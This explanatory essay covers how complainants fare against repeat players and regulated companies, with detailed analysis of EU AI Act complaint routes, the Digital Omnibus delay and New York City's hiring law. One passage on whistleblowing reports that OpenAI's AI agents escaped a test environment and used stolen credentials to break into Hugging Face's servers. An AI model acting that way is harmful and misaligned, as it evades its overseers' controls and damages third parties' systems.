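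### Lost cases and helpers who are not lawyers

Organised claimants can gain even when they lose in court. In the 1970s, a study in Washington State found that jobs held mostly by women paid about 20 per cent less than men's jobs of comparable worth. One governor set aside $7 million to start closing the gap, and the next cancelled it. Quimbee's case summary, *American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees AFL-CIO (AFSCME) v. Washington*, recounts that unions representing 15,500 state workers then sued. They won at trial and lost on appeal. One of them, the Washington Federation of State Employees, then pressed the incoming governor instead of going to the Supreme Court. By its own account, this led to the largest settlement in the state's history.

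McCann, in *Rights at Work* (1994), studied more than a dozen of these pay equity campaigns and interviewed over 140 union and feminist activists. He found that lawsuits gave campaigners a way to define their cause and argue for it in terms of rights, even where the courts did nothing about wages. Campaigners also used court rulings as leverage in contract negotiations. But these workers already had unions, and most knew who their employer was and what it paid. Rejected job applicants would have to build an organisation before they could make much use of a lost case.

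Individuals can also get help that costs far less than a lawsuit. In work from 1998 that Epp summarises, Kritzer found that people with cases before administrative bodies did substantially better with an experienced representative, whether or not the representative was a lawyer. This supports Galanter against Lempert on the value of experience. A trade union adviser who had handled fifty complaints about hiring software might do as well as a lawyer who had handled none, and for less money. Help of this kind doesn't benefit everyone equally, which may be an advantage. In the American tax audits, high-status taxpayers who used a representative even lost the trust that auditors would otherwise have given them.

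### Objections and replies

A representative body has its own aims, and the person it represents may not share them. The first claimant would be better off with €3,000, while the organisation wants a ruling. Funders have aims too. Arthur von Briesen, who expanded legal aid for immigrants in New York, recommended it as a protection against communism. Cummings (2018) notes that even the most famous victories of progressive lawyers, such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools, now serve as warnings about lawyers and courts that overreach.

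Defenders can reply that without the organisation the first claimant might never have known she had a claim. Ordinary lawyers don't always put their clients first either. Felstiner and colleagues describe research in which American lawyers talked consumers out of complaints, partly to avoid offending businesses that might become clients. Lawyers' practice varies, though, and in another study clients set the objective in 67 of 82 cases.

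The law can limit the conflict by letting a body act only when an affected individual authorises it. She can then take the €3,000, but she has to identify the injury before the body can act. A body that can act in its own name can pursue harms that the people affected have not noticed, but they cannot call it off. For a hidden harm such as a biased screening tool, the second arrangement seems better, provided that someone oversees the body.

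Money is a harder problem, as Epp's own history shows. The American Fund for Public Service, which paid for many of the ACLU's cases in the 1920s, lost much of its wealth in the crash of 1929 and dissolved in 1942. A federal legal services programme got 80 cases onto the Supreme Court's agenda after 1965, but Congress replaced it in 1974 with a more conservative body. By the early 1980s, some 150 federal statutes let judges order a losing defendant to pay the winner's lawyers, which gives organisations an income that doesn't depend on donors. But some research found that judges rarely made such awards in suits against officials for violating constitutional rights. Epp's argument therefore implies that the gains may stop when funding ends.

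People outside any group may also miss out. In his 1999 essay, Epp wrote that the truly poor still gained very little from the legal system, and had perhaps fallen further behind since 1974. The people who gained were less wealthy one-shotters in general. Felstiner and colleagues similarly remarked that the members of the American consumer movement were all middle-class.

However, a rule won by one person can help people who have never heard of the organisation behind it, as the Monroes' ruling did. News of a win can also help others name their own injuries. When a Chicago television programme featured a woman who had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women phoned the station with similar stories. Those women still had to make their own claims, so a public win helps people more with naming an injury than with the later steps.

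Finally, claimants may win their cases while companies shape the law, as Albiston argued about family leave. Depoorter (2016) reports a related fear among scholars that repeated defeats strengthen bad precedents and reduce support for the cause. An organisation can counter this by choosing strong cases, refusing to settle them and appealing against bad rulings. But it cannot stop the second claimant, the man who has lost his paperwork, from going ahead alone and giving the company the ruling it wants. The reply therefore works only if organisations handle a large share of the claims.

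### What the view predicts

If this view is right, the wording of a right to complain matters less than who may use it on behalf of others and whether they can afford to. Suppose two countries give people the same right to complain about an AI system, but one also lets consumer groups file while the other accepts complaints only from the person harmed. The first country should see more complaints on behalf of people of modest means, better evidence, and more decisions that change things for people who never filed. A generous right should achieve little if there are no organisations to use it, as in India.

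Organised claimants should make the most difference where harm is hard to notice, as in hiring or lending, and less where the person can see it herself, as when she finds an intimate picture of herself online. Organisations that already bring complaints for others, such as the European privacy group noyb, offer a way to check this. The view would be weaker if their complaints got no further than similar ones from individuals, or if only their own members benefited. Kritzer's comparison of countries already gives reason for caution, because the countries' rules on who may sue presumably differed more than their rates of claiming did.

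## The view that regulated companies reshape the rules from inside

Galanter and Epp mostly studied what happens after someone makes a claim. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, focused more on the years after a law passes, when companies are working out how to obey it. She argued that companies largely settle what the law means in that period, and that judges later accept their interpretation. On this view, a complainant with a good lawyer, an organisation behind her and a sympathetic judge can still lose, because everyone involved is measuring the company by a standard that companies designed.

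### How a procedure comes to count as compliance

Edelman's main example was Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids job discrimination without defining it. Waldman (2020) sets out Edelman's account in *Privacy Law's False Promise*. Employers who don't know what a vague rule requires ask their lawyers and personnel managers, who describe the law mainly as a risk of lawsuits. To reduce that risk, these advisers write anti-discrimination policies, appoint diversity officers and set up grievance procedures. They also swap ideas with colleagues at other employers, so most large employers soon have much the same measures.

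The procedures then change what happens to complaints. A woman who thinks her manager passed her over because of her sex goes first to the diversity officer, who works for the company and may treat her complaint as a personality clash. If she sues, the company's lawyers point to the procedure as a sign of good faith. Judges at first only mentioned such procedures, then treated them as evidence of good faith, and eventually some accepted their existence as sufficient proof of it.

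For example, in the 2000 New York case *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a worker said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's complaint procedure required her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged that the procedure was deficient but ruled for the employer, on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do".

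Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, tried to measure how much this kind of reasoning affects who wins. Law students read 1,024 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and noted each time a judge counted a policy or procedure in the employer's favour without examining whether it worked. In the district courts, this happened in 20 to 30 per cent of rulings in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35 per cent by 1999. Each unexamined procedure was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything, enough to reduce an even chance to one in four. Procedures that judges examined and found adequate were associated with only a slightly larger fall.

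Krieger and colleagues couldn't tell whether an employer's procedure swayed the judges or whether judges who had already made up their minds used it to justify the result. Politics doesn't explain the pattern, which held when they compared rulings by the same judge and was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. But a judge who finds a claim hopeless has little reason to look closely at the employer's procedures, and that could produce some of the link.

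Edelman didn't think all procedures were empty. Krieger and colleagues cite research which found that hiring goals with timetables, for which an outside agency held employers to account, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. She objected to officials who don't check whether a procedure is empty. A court would be doing this if it counted Workday's bias testing in the company's favour without seeing the results.

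### Companies as their own courts

Galanter predicted in 1974 that if weaker parties became better organised, companies that deal with the same people repeatedly would develop private ways of handling disputes. Epp thinks Galanter was right, and that large employers have done this most in job discrimination disputes, where individuals had become a real threat to them.

Edelman and Suchman (1999), in *When the "Haves" Hold Court*, describe four connected changes. Large organisations increasingly run themselves by law-like rules, settle disputes privately, employ their own lawyers and use their own security staff in place of the police. In their view, such a company has become a legal system in its own right, not just a repeat player in the public courts. It writes the rules and chooses who applies them. Mediators in discrimination disputes came almost entirely from management, according to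 Epp's summary, so they had good reason to share management's view.

Weaker parties may gain something in the short run. A worker is better off if she can demand a hearing before her boss dismisses her. But people outside the dispute lose out, because a private hearing produces no public ruling. If Workday had quietly compensated Mobley in 2021, he might have been spared years of litigation, but other applicants wouldn't have Judge Lin's ruling on software vendors.

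### Privacy offices

Waldman, a law professor, thinks the same thing is happening to privacy law. He interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, attended their conferences and looked at the compliance software that vendors sell them. The GDPR requires companies to take more care where their use of data poses a higher risk to the people the data is about. Privacy staff recognised this, but a deputy general counsel told Waldman that many of the programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits or having to testify before Congress. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

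Waldman's best evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of American privacy law. In 2011 the FTC ordered Google to have an independent assessor review its privacy programme every two years. Waldman read a redacted version of the first report. It concluded, in words that closely followed the FTC's order, that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. The evidence it cited was Google's own answers to the assessor's questions. An FTC official could file this report as proof of compliance without anyone outside Google having checked the process.

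Waldman told Solove, another privacy scholar, that the GDPR is vulnerable because it relies on companies to govern themselves through impact assessments, privacy offices and record-keeping, which they are good at turning into box-ticking. He accepts that many privacy staff sincerely want to protect customers. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading chief privacy officers and found that several saw themselves as stewards of customers' data. Fear of a large fine may also persuade boards to listen to privacy officers. Waldman's interviews show how compliance staff think and work, but not whether people's data would be safer without privacy offices.

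### Capture and compliance costs

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards the industry it oversees, is one of economists' explanations of how companies can benefit from rules that seem to restrain them. The economist George Stigler made the best-known case for it in 1971. Suppose that a narrower definition of "AI incident" would save ten developers €5 million a year each, and would cost 10 million users €5 a year each in uninvestigated harm. The totals are the same, but each developer has good reason to send a lawyer to the consultation, while hardly any user will read the notice. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials hear mostly from developers, depend on them for technical information, and may hope to work for them one day.

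Capture is hard to prove, because a regulator who agrees with an industry may simply have heard a good argument. Capture also differs from Edelman's theory, in which an official can side with the complainant and still accept an empty procedure. The finding about liberal judges fits her theory better, since those judges had no obvious wish to help employers.

The other explanation is cost. Suppose a rule requires every seller of hiring software to keep records, pay for an annual audit and employ someone to handle complaints, at a cost of €400,000 a year regardless of the seller's size. Two companies each charge €200,000 per customer and make a 15 per cent profit.

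| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 20 |
| Revenue | €2 billion | €4 million |
| Profit before the rule | €300 million | €600,000 |
| Cost of the rule per customer | €40 | €20,000 |
| Profit after the rule | €299.6 million | €200,000 |

The small company loses two-thirds of its profit, and the large one loses about 0.1 per cent. If the small company gives up and its 20 customers move to the large one, they add €600,000 to the large company's profit, leaving it €200,000 better off than before the rule, even after paying to comply.

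A size threshold can reverse the burden. If the rule applied only to companies with more than, say, €500 million in revenue (some American state AI laws use revenue thresholds), the small company would keep its €600,000 and only its large competitor would pay. A disadvantage of €40 per customer would barely affect the large company, but it could no longer expect the rule to drive out small rivals. Real costs are also never completely fixed, since a company with more customers will usually receive more complaints.

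Small companies can cut the cost of complying by buying ready-made checklists and templates, which is one reason vendors sell them. But Waldman worries about these products, so a rule that is cheaper to follow may also accomplish less.

### Evidence from arbitration

Many American companies make customers and employees agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of to court. The arbitrator's decision is normally final. Horton (2025) collected 582 such clauses used by the 500 largest American corporations. An outside body usually runs the arbitration, so it isn't fully in-house, but the company chooses that body in advance. Arbitrators are paid by the case or the hour, and critics worry that they will favour a company that could hire them again.

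Alexander Colvin tested this on 1,213 employment arbitration decisions. An employee's odds of winning were about 49 per cent lower against an employer that appeared in the data more than once, and about 40 per cent lower when the employer had already appeared before the same arbitrator.

*Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) used a much larger set of 40,775 consumer, employment and medical cases filed with four arbitration providers between 2010 and 2016. In several kinds of case, companies that arbitrated very often did better than companies that appeared once. But claimants also did better when their law firm had arbitrated before, and in a number of settings the firm's experience affected the result more than anything else measured. People without a lawyer did very badly, as the table of win rates shows. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and JAMS are large providers,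 and Kaiser is a health plan that sends its patients' malpractice claims to its own arbitration system.

| Type of case | All claimants | Claimants without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer, JAMS | 21% | 6% |
| Employment, AAA | 22% | 10% |
| Employment, JAMS | 31% | 10% |
| Medical malpractice, Kaiser | 16% | Under 1% |

Some of that gap must come from lawyers turning down weak cases. Experienced firms also settled more of their cases, so the ones that reached a decision may not be typical. The companies' advantage is harder to explain this way. Most of the successful repeat companies settled no more often than one-time companies, and the most frequent employers at the AAA settled 10 percentage points less often.

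The court studies left open whether experience or money makes the difference. A later draft paper, Chandrasekher and Horton's *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*, examines 14,691 AAA consumer cases, of which 4,570 ended in a decision. Only 14 companies had appeared more than 100 times, yet they were involved in 37 per cent of the cases. A consumer facing one of them was 21 percentage points less likely to win than a consumer facing a one-time company. But when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, it did no better in later cases than in earlier ones. That favours Lempert's view that size and money matter more than practice. The draft is marked preliminary, and companies such as AT&T may have learned what they needed before the data begin in 2010.

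Companies may benefit mainly because most people with small claims give up, so losing to the few who persist costs them little. Win rates don't capture this. In April 2011 the Supreme Court let companies enforce clauses that stop customers from bringing a class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same claim. Business groups had said that people would bring small claims to arbitration themselves. Filings rose from about 400 to about 600 a month across the four providers, but a single class action could once have covered thousands or even millions of people. Consumers filing without a lawyer fell from 62 a month to 55, and employees from 36 to 23. An Ernst & Young employee who said the firm owed her about $1,867 in overtime would have had to spend around $200,000 to prove it.

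Organised claimants have partly solved this by filing many cases at once. One law firm filed 1,354 employment cases against Macy's on a single day in 2013, which is close to a class action.

### Whether internal procedures can still help people

Defenders of private systems can fairly say that people with small claims usually have no alternative. If an app overcharges a user by €30, an internal complaint desk that refunds her within a week is worth more to her than a right to sue. Arbitration has some of the same strengths. At the leading providers, most claimants paid no fees, and AAA consumer cases that reached a decision took 255 days on average. The fall in the number of people filing on their own suggests that low fees aren't enough, but an internal desk is much easier to use than an arbitrator. Companies rarely publish what their desks do, so outsiders can't tell how many users get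 refunds.

Companies also need their procedures to look fair, or people will stop using them and go to court or the press. Edelman and Suchman acknowledge this pressure, and Epp expects it to be strongest where workers know their rights. He also suggests that a union may make an internal system fairer. However, looking fair can be easier than being fair. Krieger and colleagues describe experiments by Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues in which white people and men judged hypothetical companies with diversity programmes to be fair, even after reading facts that showed those companies treating women or minorities badly. Complainants may be harder to fool, since they know how their own cases ended.

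### How companies can gain from cases they lose

Galanter's theory predicts that repeat players will win more often than equally deserving opponents. Under Edelman's theory, companies can benefit overall even if they lose most of their cases.

Suppose a lender uses AI to score loan applicants, and an authority upholds 50 complaints about the scores in one year. Each time, it orders the lender to add a human review. The lender hires two reviewers, who have three minutes per file and confirm almost every score. The next year, when applicants complain, the authority checks that a review took place and closes the cases. The lender lost all 50 original complaints, but the review it had to add now protects it against later ones, and the scores are much the same.

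To detect this, researchers would have to find out not only who won, but also what the authority checked, what it ordered, and whether the harm fell afterwards. Suppose people complain that a lender's scoring tool wrongly refuses them loans. If the authority tests the tool and wrongful refusals fall, Edelman's theory fails in that case, however many complaints the lender wins. The theory holds up if the authority accepts a policy document and the wrongful refusals continue, even if complainants usually win.

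The two theories also differ on how much an experienced adviser can help. Galanter would expect an adviser who has handled fifty complaints to close much of the gap. Edelman would expect the same adviser to do well against lenders that skipped the review and badly against lenders that carried out a useless one.

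## Who is allowed to complain under the new AI laws

The EU's AI Act gives most people somewhere to complain, but what they can complain about and what they get in return depend on who they are. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and that other companies can build on. It also supervises some AI systems, and national authorities supervise the rest.

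### Three routes to the AI Office

By August 2026, the AI Office had published details of three ways to reach it.

| | General complaint (Article 85) | Downstream complaint (Article 89(2)) | Whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any person, company or organisation | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | People with a professional link to a provider, such as employees, contractors and shareholders |
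| About what | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55, the duties of model makers | Breaches by model makers, and by providers of systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Anonymously? | No | No | Yes |
| What the filer is owed | A reference number, and a message if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit | The same, after the Commission has examined the information | Confirmation within 7 working days, a decision on remit within 14, and feedback within 3 months (6 in exceptional cases) |

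The European Commission says the general complaint form is only for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive control. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Complaints about other systems go to a national authority.

The AI Office makes firmer promises to anonymous insiders than to complainants who give their names. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes deadlines for handling insiders' reports that resemble those in the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 EU law that protects workers who report wrongdoing. The AI Office does not promise a reply by any date to people who use the two complaint routes.

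The European Commission has published no figures on how many people or companies have used any of the three routes. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes them without giving numbers, although the whistleblower tool had been open for eight months by then. The AI Office must publish its decisions against the providers of AI systems it supervises, but a complaint that leads to no decision leaves no public record.

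### The duties that only companies and insiders can complain about

Articles 53 to 55 set the rules for general-purpose models. Every maker must keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

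The general form excludes all of these duties. Suppose a novelist thinks a company trained a model on her books and then published a summary too vague for her to check. She can't use the form to complain about the summary, but a company that sells a proofreading app built on the model can complain about it, even if it has lost nothing.

The legal explanation is that Article 85 lets people complain to a "market surveillance authority", the type of body that checks products on sale, while the AI Office enforces the model rules under a separate part of the Act. A practical argument is that companies that build on a model need its documentation to make their own products safe, and they can support a complaint with their correspondence with the maker. This argument is much weaker for the training-data summary. According to the Act's preamble, the summary is meant to help people such as copyright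 holders enforce their rights, yet they have no formal way to complain that it is missing.

The novelist could still write to the AI Office, but it would be free to ignore her letter. She could also take her complaint to the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but they are unlikely to consider her summary dangerous.

### Complaints under Article 85 and under privacy law

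Article 85 lets people complain even if they have not been harmed. By contrast, under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, people can complain only about the use of their own data, and each country decides whether a privacy group may complain without someone's authorisation. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists consumers and public interest organisations among the possible users of the AI Office's form. A consumer group could therefore test a lending tool itself and complain about it before any borrower noticed a problem. Epp's view of organised claimants supports this approach.

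The same openness helps companies. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a company could use Article 85 against its competitors.

The AI Act lets more people complain than the GDPR does, but it owes them less. Under the GDPR, a privacy authority must investigate a complaint to the extent appropriate and tell the person about its progress and outcome. If the authority rejects the complaint or gives no update for three months, the person can take it to court. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, an authority only has to take a complaint into account, so the complaint is in effect a tip-off. If a market surveillance authority decides not to investigate a hiring tool, Article 85 gives the job applicant who complained no decision to challenge.

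The company a complaint is about has clear rights if the AI Office opens a case against it. It can see the file, comment on the preliminary findings and go to the EU's Court of Justice. It can also offer commitments, which the AI Office can accept and then close the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. Commitments could produce good results quickly, but if they are a policy and a training course that nobody tests, Edelman would expect the company to use them to turn the complaint into protection for itself.

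The official reply is that people can get a remedy without Article 85. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* reproduces, states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm. This is partly true. A rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination. Consumer groups can also sue on behalf of consumers over breaches of the Act, although job applicants may not count as consumers. But the applicant would need evidence for a lawsuit, and Mobley's case shows how hard that is to get. An authority with the power to inspect the tool could collect it for her.

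### A rejected job applicant

Suppose the 58-year-old bookkeeper lives in the EU and suspects that a screening tool marked her down. She must first find the right authority. If a software company built the tool on another company's model, she needs the national authority. If the tool is part of LinkedIn, a very large platform, the AI Office supervises LinkedIn as the tool's provider, but a national authority still supervises the employer that used it, so she might have to complain to both.

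A complainant's country may not have an authority ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in the summer of 2026, reported that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the European Commission of their main contact point, a year after the deadline. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent provisional names.

For her to complain, somebody must also have broken a rule. She could complain now if the employer used AI to read her emotions in a video interview, which the Act bans, or if a chatbot interviewed her without disclosing that it was a machine. But her complaint is that the tool scored older people unfairly. The relevant duties, such as checking the training data for bias and having a person oversee the tool, are part of the rules for "high-risk" systems, which don't yet apply.

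### The Digital Omnibus delay

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that became law nine days earlier, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. It also moved the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

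The delay also reduces the number of tools that the rules will ever cover. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The cutoff was originally August 2026 and is now 16 months later, in December 2027. If a vendor launches a screening tool in October 2027 and never redesigns it, an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects in 2031 would have no complaint under the high-risk rules. Hiring software changes often, so many tools may lose the exemption, but officials will have to decide which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

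The effect on the right to an explanation is less obvious. Article 86 lets a person ask an employer, lender or other user of a high-risk system what part the AI played in a decision that seriously affects her, and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 has applied since August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An employer could therefore argue that it has nothing to explain until then, and that the exemption for older systems protects it afterwards. A court might disagree, because Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring.

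The duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them has also moved to December 2027. This duty may matter more to the bookkeeper than the right to an explanation, since she is unlikely to ask about a score she doesn't know exists. Until then she can use her GDPR right to information about fully automated decisions, but an employer can often say that a recruiter made the final choice.

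#### Who wanted the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause on the new AI rules. In November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital laws. Euronews (2025) reported that the delay would affect systems that analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications.

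The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The Future of Privacy Forum's count supports the point about authorities. Vendors could reasonably object to having to follow unfinished standards.

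BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) disputes this account. BEUC, a federation of more than 40 European consumer groups, argued that the only basis for the delay was industry's calls for a halt, and that the same companies were mainly responsible for the late standards. It also warned that without clear labels, people can't tell when AI is being used to judge them, so they can't ask for explanations or complain. BEUC is a campaign group, and its source for the claim about the standards is a letter it had signed. The warning about labels is stronger because it follows from how the Act works.

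BEUC got part of what it wanted. The Commission had proposed a deadline that depended on when the standards were ready, while BEUC asked that any extension be unconditional and limited in time. The final law has fixed dates. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they judged not to be high-risk themselves, but the final law keeps a simpler form of registration. Public authorities and some legislators shared BEUC's concerns, so it is hard to know how much BEUC contributed.

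The Omnibus benefits some smaller companies as well as large ones. Companies with fewer than 750 staff and no more than €150 million in turnover can now use simplified paperwork, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should reduce the advantage that fixed costs give to large companies. BEUC opposed the change, arguing that a credit-scoring tool can harm just as many people when a medium-sized company sells it.

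The delay supports Galanter's view that parties who expect to deal with a rule for years will try to change it in advance. The companies knew which duties would cost them money, while most of the people the duties were meant to protect did not know that a tool had scored them and had to rely on consumer groups.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of a hiring rule that relies heavily on complaints, but the city's consumer department has reported receiving few. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement and published the results in December 2025.

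The department received two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test questions about hiring tools, about three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department also checked 32 companies itself and found one apparent breach, while the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

The sample is too small to show how common breaches are across the city, and the breaches it found are only possible ones, because employers can often argue that their tools fall outside the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* found published bias audits for only 18 of 391 employers but couldn't determine how many of the others had broken the law.

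Even so, the auditors found more by looking at 32 companies than the complaint system did in two years, which makes it hard to read two complaints as a sign that employers were complying. The audit supports Felstiner and colleagues' point that a right to complain does little for people who don't know they have been injured. European authorities could also audit companies, but not for the high-risk duties until December 2027.

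### A start-up unhappy with its model supplier

Suppose a twelve-person start-up sells software that uses a large developer's model to summarise medical letters. The developer changes the model, and the summaries begin to leave out drug doses. The documentation the start-up needs to find the cause is out of date.

The start-up can complain under Article 89(2). According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), it must email a completed, signed form to the AI Office, explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the breach. Complaining is easier for the start-up than for the bookkeeper because the start-up knows who its supplier is, what the supplier owed it and when the summaries went wrong.

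Complaining could still do the start-up serious harm. PPC Land, a news site about the advertising industry, reports that the Commission keeps the personal data in a complaint for ten years after closing the file, and that the company complained about can see the file when it defends itself. The developer would therefore learn which customer had complained. It might respond with worse terms, and the start-up might have no other model to switch to. The Whistleblower Directive was not designed to protect a customer in this position. However, a dissatisfied customer could previously only negotiate, and the new channel at least lets it mention the AI Office when it does.

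A large company has less to fear from complaining, and the channel may be more useful to it. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* also counts a company that builds systems on its own model as a downstream provider. Article 89 does not clearly require the complainant to be a customer of the model maker it complains about. If the AI Office reads the article broadly, a developer with its own model and a legal department could use the channel against a rival. Fear of losing a supplier would then discourage small companies more than large ones, as Galanter would expect.

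### An employee of an AI company

Suppose an engineer at a large developer learns that her employer skipped a safety evaluation that Article 55 requires. She knows about a breach that most outsiders can't see. She can report it through the whistleblower tool and answer follow-up questions through a European Commission inbox, both anonymously. But if only four people knew about the skipped evaluation, her employer may be able to guess who reported it.

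Since August 2, 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has given employees who report breaches of the AI Act some protection against retaliation. If a company dismisses an employee and she shows in court that she had made a report, the company has to prove that it dismissed her for another reason. People who used the EU's AI whistleblower tool in its first eight months could not count on this protection. Karl Koch, who founded an initiative for AI whistleblowers, argued that older EU product safety rules might have protected some of them (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

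A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how each side can see such a dismissal. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

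OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had made staff less willing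 to disagree openly about safety. Both accounts could be partly right, since an employer can enforce a real confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient.

A whistleblower law probably would not have helped them. The EU directive mainly protects people who report breaches inside their company or to an authority, or who go public under certain conditions. California's SB 53 protects safety staff at frontier developers who take serious concerns to their managers, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. METR is a private organisation that OpenAI had invited in, and neither side has described the researchers' contact with METR as a formal report of wrongdoing. Under either law, reporting OpenAI to an authority might have protected them better than only doing the job that Korbak describes.

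## Who files privacy complaints in Europe and what follows

The European Commission has published no figures on its AI complaint routes, but Europe's privacy authorities have handled hundreds of thousands of complaints since the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Anyone who thinks a company or public body has misused their personal data can complain to their national authority free of charge.

### From filing to outcome

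The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from Ireland's privacy authority, describes a case in which someone tried to register with Cubic Telecom, an Irish company, and then asked for a copy of the personal data it held. The message included the words "I'm renouncing your service", and an outside support contractor mistook it for a request to delete everything. Cubic deleted the customer's date of birth, contact details and the email containing the request. The customer complained to the privacy authority of North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany.

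The German authority could not decide the case alone, so it sent the complaint to Dublin. Under the one-stop-shop rule, if a company handles data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU base takes the lead. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If one of them objects and the lead authority won't give way, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities vote, and the lead authority must follow the result.

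Cubic's case did not get that far. Ireland found that the company had broken the GDPR and reprimanded it, but Cubic paid no fine. The customer received the data that Cubic still had, and Cubic retrained its support staff.

The national figures in the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2021) add up to about 108,000 complaints in 2020. The true total was higher, because Italy, Norway and Portugal supplied no figures and Germany's were incomplete. According to the Irish report, 42 per cent of Ireland's GDPR complaints in 2025 were about access to personal data, like the Cubic customer's. Most of those arose from another dispute, such as a falling-out with an employer, a disagreement over money or poor customer service.

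The average time authorities took to close a complaint ranged from two months in Spain to 18 in Romania, with Ireland at five and a half (EDPB, 2023). These averages cover only closed complaints, so they leave out slow cases that are still open. One such case began in 2018, when someone asked Meta for information from internal databases that users can't download themselves. The Irish authority issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court two months later.

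### What the fine rate leaves out

Few cases end in a fine. *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis by noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, calculated from EDPB statistics that an average of 1.3 per cent of cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84 per cent, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19. The rate was 0.26 per cent in Ireland, 0.10 in France and 0.03 in the Netherlands. noyb also noted that in 2022 Spain received 15,128 privacy complaints and issued 378 privacy fines, compared with 3.7 million speeding tickets.

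The speeding comparison doesn't prove much, because a speed camera records the offence and the number plate, while a privacy authority has to find out what a company did, starting from a complaint that may have nothing to do with the GDPR. Ireland's privacy authority logged 16,160 new cases in 2025, and 3,385 went on to its complaint-handling process. Others were requests for advice, or problems with social media accounts that the GDPR doesn't cover.

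Besides fining a company, authorities can order it to change what it does, ban a use of data or issue a reprimand. Spain used these powers in 774 decisions in 2022, about twice the number of fines it issued. That was only about 5 per cent of the number of complaints it received that year.

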